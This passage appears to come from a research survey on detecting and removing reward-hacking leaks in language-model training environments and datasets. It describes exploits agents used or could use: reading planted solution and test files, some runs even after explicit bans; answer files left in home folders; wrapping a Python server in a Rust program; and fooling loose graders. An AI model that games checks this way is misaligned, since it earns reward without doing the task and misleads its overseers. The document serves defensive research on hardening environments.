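Designers can have a model write a new test to block each exploit, but these tests often reject correct code. A useful test must accept the gold patch and reject the exploit. Of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. In training, tests like these would penalise correct solutions.

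Rajan then asked a model judge whether each test blocked its exploit. Of the judge's positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and only 31 of those were right. After removing tests that failed on the gold patch, 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were still wrong because the tests accepted the exploit as well as the gold patch. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as having working repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the judge's individual verdicts were wrong often enough that running the tests is the better check wherever it is possible.

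By contrast, Zhong and colleagues' manual check found no false alarms, perhaps because their judge had a simpler task. It had to recognise from a full log that an agent had cheated, whereas Rajan's judge had to predict how a program would behave.

Judges that read logs depend partly on the agent's written reasoning. When Bercovich and colleagues removed that reasoning, a judge's AUROC for detecting hacks fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A policy that cheats without mentioning it would therefore be somewhat harder to catch.

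### Feeding the verifier wrong answers

*Fuzzing*, a technique from software testing, runs a program on large numbers of strange inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes fuzzing verifiers by generating several kinds of wrong answers, such as a reply that mentions the right number but concludes with another. The designer runs each answer through the verifier under test and a stricter one, then inspects those that only the first accepts.

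In 94 of 100 trials, a search through ready-made replies found an exploit in a deliberately faulty mathematics verifier within two attempts. This shows how quickly a policy could find such a bug, but not how common the bugs are. A more informative test found that `math-verify`, an open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All 10 contained the correct value in a sentence but didn't state it as a final answer. Whether the checker should reject them depends on what the designer asked for.

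A good verifier must be able to parse replies as well as reject wrong answers. A stricter mathematics checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers, but it could parse only 76% of all the replies, compared with 90% for `math-verify`. A checker for structured data rejected all 80 wrong answers only because it couldn't parse any of them.

Rajan used a related method on scientific tasks, corrupting the reference outputs by scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Of 40 graders, five accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optimum were missing. The attacker models had not hacked any of these five tasks. An attacker looks for an easy way to get the reward, so it can miss loose grading that corrupted outputs reveal.

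### Planting a leak on purpose

Designers can also add a leak themselves to measure how readily a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines environments in which the designer plants known opportunities to cheat and a program can determine with certainty whether an agent took them. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder called `admin` and logged every access to those files.

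When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs with no warning and 59.8% with the general request. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs after an explicit ban on reading the folder.

Roth and colleagues point out that every flag marks a real access and that the rates are a lower bound on hacking, because agents may cheat in ways the log doesn't cover. But not every access is a hack, since the notice in the folder explains what the files are for without forbidding agents to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Accesses in runs with explicit bans are clearer evidence of cheating.

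How often a model exploits one kind of planted leak doesn't predict how it behaves with other kinds. Of the four models Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions. Designers also can't use planted leaks to find the accidental leaks in an environment.

### Auditing while the policy trains

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training Avalon-M1, but first found many types of fault in the policy's own attempts. They ran an audit every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. Every audit made four kinds of check:

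- **Invariants** are rules that no session should break. A session should have only one final result, for instance, and its reward should be a finite number.
- **Health rates** count sessions lost to crashes and other technical failures.
- **Signatures** are traces of known exploits, such as an attempt to read the grader's files, a download from a code-hosting site, or text in the feedback that resembles the reference answer.
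- **Scores** can give away an exploit when many sessions end on exactly the same value, often because of a constant answer. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team also rebuilt the submitted program from the agent's edits and checked what it did.

Rebuilding the best submissions can catch an exploit that has no known signature. In one environment, agents had to write a version of the Redis database in Rust. One submission was a small Rust program that launched a server written in Python. Its outputs could be correct, so the score alone wouldn't reveal the exploit.

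The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. During the run, it merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many had nothing to do with leaks. The team fixed failures that ended sessions in 49 environments, and wrong grading or broken tasks in 34. These faults matter too, because a policy trains on a mistaken score of zero as if it were a real failure.

Safeguards also blocked some honest programs, so Zarov and colleagues recommend measuring each safeguard on real sessions and making blocks easy to reconsider.

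### Cost, coverage and false alarms

| Method | Reported scale or cost | What it can miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack checked by execution (Rajan) | $14.36 in model calls for 49 tasks | Exploits beyond the attacker's ability | A valid fix that differs from the gold patch |
| Hacker-fixer loop (Zhong and colleagues) | About 24 hours for 100 KernelBench tasks | Exploits beyond the attacker's ability | A repaired verifier that rejects honest work |
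| Fuzzing (*Before the Model Learns the Bug*) | An ordinary computer | Errors of a kind nobody generated | A correct answer in an unusual format |
| Planted leak (Roth and colleagues) | About $2,500 for 2,225 runs | Every leak that the designer didn't plant | Reading a file that no rule forbids |
| Audits during training (Zarov and colleagues) | 10,000 to 100,000 sessions per audit | Exploits with no signature and an ordinary score | An honest program that resembles a known exploit |

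Attacks before training cost little compared with the training. Checking the SWE-agent-LM-32B trajectories cost $45.88 in model calls, about five cents per trajectory. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and 12.7% of that, about $330,000, went to grading. Only part of the grading money paid for detecting hacks, because the grader also ranked solutions by quality.

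An audit before training still covers far fewer attempts than training does. Suppose an exploit turns up once in 1,000 attempts. Three attacks on the environment would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. One of Zarov and colleagues' larger audits averaged about 680 sessions per environment, which would give a chance of about 49%, and five such audits would raise this to 97%. An attacker told to cheat may find the exploit more often than a policy that is only trying to score well, but the policy also changes as it learns.

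Fixing one leak can also lead the policy to exploit another, as when agents turned to GitHub after losing access to a repository's history. Xiaomi's team kept reviewing trajectories after its attacking agent stopped finding new exploits. Confirmed hacks earned no reward and stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout the run, but that figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

Reviewing trajectories during training, by contrast, can reveal a hack only after it has happened. By the time reviewers catch it, several updates may already have reinforced it, and closing the leak doesn't remove what the policy has learned.

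## Can a generator be made free of leaks?

A designer has to decide whether a feature is a leak before removing it. In 2021 and 2022, researchers argued over whether a simple feature that predicts the answer is always a fault. They were discussing language data written by people, but the arguments also apply to generators.

### Should one word ever predict the answer?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argue that understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, and that context can reverse what any one piece contributes. A hostile review can negate "amazing" or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader would never judge a review by that word alone. They conclude that in a task meant to test understanding, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. They call a task a *competency problem*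 if all labels are equally likely given any one feature. They grant that someone who only wants to sort film reviews should use "amazing".

Their model of how such correlations arise is *rejection sampling*. Someone draws items from an unbiased source with two labels. When a certain feature appears with the label 0, they reject the item with probability r and draw another. Among the items they keep that have the feature, the share with the label 1 is

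1 / (2 − r),

which rises from 50% with no rejection to 100% when r is 1. Collecting more data the same way doesn't help, because the number of items isn't in the formula.

Gardner and colleagues offer this as a rough model of the outcome of human bias, not of how people write. But a program can work exactly this way. SimpleLogic's labels-first sampler discards about 29% of the random rules that conclude a false adjective. Setting r to 0.29 gives 59%, which is the share of surviving random rules that conclude a true adjective.

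The model leads to a test. If a feature appears in n items and a share p̂ of them have a particular label, then for two equally common labels

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / (0.5/√n).

A word that appears in 1,000 items, 58% of them labelled "yes", has a z of 0.08/0.0158, or about 5.1. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI at an overall significance level of 1%. The Bonferroni correction for that many tests requires a z of about 4.96, so this word would narrowly count as an artefact. The table shows how the threshold changes with n in a two-label dataset.

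| Items containing the word | Share with one label that triggers the test | Rejection rate r that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.8% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 57.8% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 50.8% | 3% |

In SNLI, the test flagged many ordinary words, such as "for", "to" and "near", as well as obvious cues like "nobody". Gardner and colleagues checked whether a trained model had learned these correlations by giving it single words with no other text. For each label, the predicted probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z than for those with the lowest. The model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

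The test checks one feature at a time, so it would miss the main leak in CLADDER's treatment questions, which depends on two facts together.

### Pizza and "amazing"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that single-feature correlations are not all alike. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment in a set of restaurant reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentiment positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes the sentiment negative.

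Eisenstein made this precise with a toy generator of sentences, each with a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment, but the subject can still predict it, for example if reviewers tend to like pizza. The adjective predicts it because people usually say "delicious" and seldom "not disgusting". If positive and negative sentences are equally common and 95% of each contain no negation, a sentence with a positive adjective is positive 95% of the time. To stop the adjective and the verb phrase from each predicting the sentiment on their own, the generator would have to negate half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, which is far from how natural text works.

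Eisenstein therefore suggests concentrating on features that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the correct label. "Pizza" is such a feature, but "amazing" isn't. Identifying these features requires knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write down a complete causal model of language. Designers of generators can identify them more easily, because a program that computes its own answers shows which variables the answers depend on.

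Some features fall between the two kinds. Adding a rule to a logic puzzle can change the answer, but the number of rules alone never determines it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from those that are necessary but not sufficient, and argues that the latter are more common in language tasks. A model should take such features into account without relying on them alone.

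### How much balancing is too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extended Gardner and colleagues' argument but reached a different recommendation. Their example training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". If the pairs were balanced too, longer combinations could still predict the label, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. They leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would remove the leaks and keep the signal.

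They also argue that some correlations are worth learning because text leaves so much unsaid. A model asked who the US president is should name the current one, even though the right answer would differ if the question were about 2019 or a television series. Balancing away such defaults would remove useful knowledge. They make an exception for social stereotypes, and accept that balancing can remove some harmful cues.

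The case for defaults is strong for general language data but weak for puzzles. Outside SimpleLogic, there is no reason for a puzzle with 80 rules to be more likely to be true, so a model loses nothing by not learning to link the number of rules to the answer. The obstacle for puzzles is the computation needed to remove the cues. In SimpleLogic, discarding enough puzzles to remove several cues at once took too much computation, so the choice of method matters.

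### Throwing out the easy items

Balancing requires a list of cues. *AFLite*, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied in detail, does without one by removing whatever a simple classifier finds easy:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the data, set that sample aside, and use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
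2. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
3. Score each item by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
4. Remove the highest-scoring items and repeat until too few are above a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

They applied this to SNLI using RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The scores are percentages, and guessing would score about 33%.

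| | Full SNLI | Random subset | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The hypothesis alone still reveals a good deal about the answer. People also did worse on the filtered items, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

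A milder filter, which kept 182,000 items, improved training in some respects. HANS tests whether models rely on words shared by the two sentences. On one part of it, RoBERTa scored 94.1% after training on the filtered data, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random subset the size of the filtered set. Filtering seems to have weakened this shortcut. On questions that needed general knowledge, however, the model did slightly worse after training on the filtered data than on the random subset.

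The main objection is that the filter tailors the data to one model's weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four test sets with 18 models. The ranking of the tested models depended on which model had done the filtering, and a model built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. The surviving items were also more likely to be ones on which human annotators had disagreed. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. Phang and colleagues note that some of the changes in ranking could be noise, since small differences in score change the order when every model is close to chance.

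For training data, tailoring might be an advantage, because a designer could filter with the policy's own starting model and remove the cues the policy would find first. Disputed labels would do more harm, though, because training would reward the policy for wrong answers. Filtering also becomes outdated quickly. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that the best score on HellaSwag, a filtered benchmark, was 47% at first, and later models reached 93%.

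### Pairs that differ in one respect

Another approach is to write items in pairs that differ in their answers and in as little else as possible. For VQA, a set of questions about pictures, researchers took each question and added a second picture that changed the answer. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer twice, so it can't get both right.

Generators can make such pairs automatically. In the SimpleLogic puzzle about Alice, the proof that she is dull uses the rule "If tame, then friendly". Suppose another rule is "If brave, then quiet", and Alice isn't brave. Swapping the two conclusions gives "If tame, then quiet" and "If brave, then friendly". If there is no other proof that Alice is dull, the answer changes from true to false. Both versions have the same number of facts and rules, and each adjective appears as a condition, and as a conclusion, as many times in one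 version as in the other. In a dataset of such pairs, none of these counts can predict the answer, whether or not the designer thought of them. The generator would recompute each answer by forward chaining and keep only the swaps that change it.

The puzzles would still contain cues in how the rules connect, such as whether a rule links a fact directly to the query. Pairing is also more efficient than discarding, because it balances many features at once. But it would make the data less varied, since every puzzle would have a near-copy.

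Edits can introduce new cues, for example if an editor always reverses a sentence by adding "not". Gardner and colleagues derive that edits remove correlations between single words and labels if they change the label about half the time, though the derivation relies on independence assumptions that they admit are unrealistic. When people edited questions in the reading test BoolQ, they changed the label close to half the time, and most of the correlations disappeared from the edited questions. In IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals.

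The IMDb edits look better by Eisenstein's standard. When a designer trains on both the original and edited versions of each review, any word the editor didn't change appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. Only the words the editor replaced stay correlated with the label, and many of those, like "amazing", determine the sentiment.

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes these *sensitivity tests* from *invariance tests*, which change something irrelevant and check that the model's prediction stays the same. Both are useful, because a model that changed its answer after every edit would pass the sensitivity tests but fail the invariance tests.

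### Randomising, mixing and hiding

The easiest repair is usually to randomise a feature that is irrelevant to the answer. For example, designers can shuffle multiple-choice options, and they could randomise the direction of each influence in CLADDER's stories. Later filtering can undo the randomisation, as SimpleLogic's quota of puzzles at each depth may have done, so designers should rerun their tests on the final dataset.

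Randomising one feature also leaves the others in place. CLADDER replaced the nouns with nonsense words, and Clarke and colleagues note that models' scores hardly changed. The shortcut of comparing two probabilities works just as well with nonsense words.

*Mixing independently written generators* dilutes the faults of each. Suppose length gives away every answer from one of ten yes/no generators and none from the others. In an equal mix of the ten, guessing from length is right only 55% of the time. But a policy that recognises the leaky generator's template can still use length to get all of that generator's items right, so a designer should test each generator separately before combining them.

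Mixing generators also works poorly when they share faults. Gardner and colleagues make this point about people, whose biases tend to cancel out in a large group unless something like shared instructions pushes everyone the same way. Generators written by one language model may likewise share biases.

A third option is to *keep the generator private*. Clarke and colleagues propose this for causal reasoning tests and cite a competition between causal inference methods as a precedent. They doubt that anyone can build a generator faithful enough to contain only real-world patterns, so they would hide an imperfect one and its data from model developers. If hiding them isn't practical, they would always report the score of a simple model trained on the public data.

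Keeping a generator private stops a model from learning the generator's patterns before the test, but the model can still exploit some of them without prior exposure. Privacy also prevents outside audits, and Clarke and colleagues could hardly have found CLADDER's faults without its public code. In training, privacy offers no protection, because the policy sees the generator's output at every step. A sensible compromise for tests would be to keep the generator private, let an independent auditor inspect it, and publish the simple model's score.

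### Checks on environments that models write

Language models now write many training environments, and designers check them in very different ways. *ReSyn* had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write generators and verifiers for reasoning puzzles, of which 418 passed filtering. A model judge checked the questions for "logical loopholes", and a statistical test required the solving model's success rate to fall as difficulty rose. The judge also favoured verifiers that check an answer against the puzzle's rules, without a stored solution. The published checks don't include a partial-input baseline or a surface classifier.

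The difficulty test can easily miss a leak. Suppose a model can solve 90% of the easiest items and 10% of the hardest, and a cue gives it the right answer on 70% of the items it can't solve. Its success rate still falls from 97% on the easiest items to 73% on the hardest, so the environment passes.

*ReSyn* also offers some evidence about the variety of environments. With about 16,000 training items in each case, a model scored 75.2% on a reasoning benchmark after training on 400 environments, 69.9% after 100 and 71.2% after 25. The score was highest with 400 environments but didn't rise consistently with their number, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much the model relied on leaks.

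Environments for command-line agents need other checks. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), each stage of construction ends with a check that the expected files exist, which would not detect an extra file containing the answer. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) requires the reference solution to pass a private verifier in a fresh sandbox, and hides both the solution and the verifier from the agent. This prevents the most direct leak, but other files supplied to the agent could still reveal the answer. The system expanded 639 starting tasks into 37,484 by creating new tasks from accepted ones, so a leak in an accepted task could spread to the tasks derived from it.

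*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more demanding check, in which an adversarial agent tried to earn full reward with an incorrect or incomplete solution. The team discarded every task on which it succeeded. The team had also found synthetic tasks in which the agent was supposed to treat a program as a black box but could open and reverse-engineer it. As with AFLite, which tasks remain depends on the adversary's ability.

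*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* includes the most detailed audit. GPT-5.4 read each environment's instructions, setup files and verifier without running anything, then gave it one of eight verdicts, including "answer leak". One leaky task required the agent to investigate an incident using a video, a program and recorded network traffic, but a file called `ground_truth.json` in the agent's home folder listed the three events it had to find. In another, the agent had to decrypt a vault and analyse a program to work out a 12-byte signature, but the signature already appeared on 42 lines of a test log.

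GPT-5.4 judged only 35.8% of the environments in one public collection to be clean, and 10.1% and 3.3% in two others. The most common fault was a weak verifier. Even these percentages may be too high, because when Claude Opus 4.8 independently judged a sample from the first collection, it found faults in 9 of the 15 environments that GPT-5.4 had called clean. It also found faults in 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective. The two models chose the same verdict only 22.5% of the time, partly because an environment can have several faults. The audit is therefore better at rejecting bad environments than at certifying good ones or counting answer leaks.

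### Which leaks are worth removing

Discarding faulty environments shrinks the training set, but the loss may be acceptable. In that audit, about 3,500 of 14,399 environments remained after faulty ones and tasks that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve were removed. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these averaged 19.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 17.7 for one trained on 3,500 drawn at random from the full collection. The first run also penalised repetitive behaviour, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison, models from 2 to 27 billion parameters gained more from the filtered environments than from the full collection. These results support removing faulty environments in general, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from removing answer leaks.

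Repairing an environment preserves scale but can make the task unfair. Most of the model-written repair tests that Rajan could check rejected the correct fix. Zeng and colleagues replay honest solutions after a repair to make sure they still work. Other repairs make the environment less realistic. For instance, cutting off the network also stops an agent from looking up documentation as a developer would.

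The leaks to remove first are those that work on many tasks and earn more reward than honest work. A model that copies from an answer file is right every time, so training keeps reinforcing the copying, and deleting the file takes almost no effort. Constant answers that score well and options in a predictable order are also easy to fix. Exploits that involve tampering deserve priority even when rare, because there is evidence that learning to cheat can spread to other behaviour.

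It is harder to decide whether to remove a weak statistical cue. If a cue is right 55% of the time, training stops reinforcing it once the policy passes more than 55% of its attempts. If the policy learns the task quickly, the designer could leave the cue in and use pairs that reverse it to check whether the policy still depends on it. If the policy can barely learn the task, the cue may be the only thing that raises its reward, so removing it matters much more. If removing it would take too much work, the designer can make the task easier at first, so that honest attempts succeed more often than the cue does.
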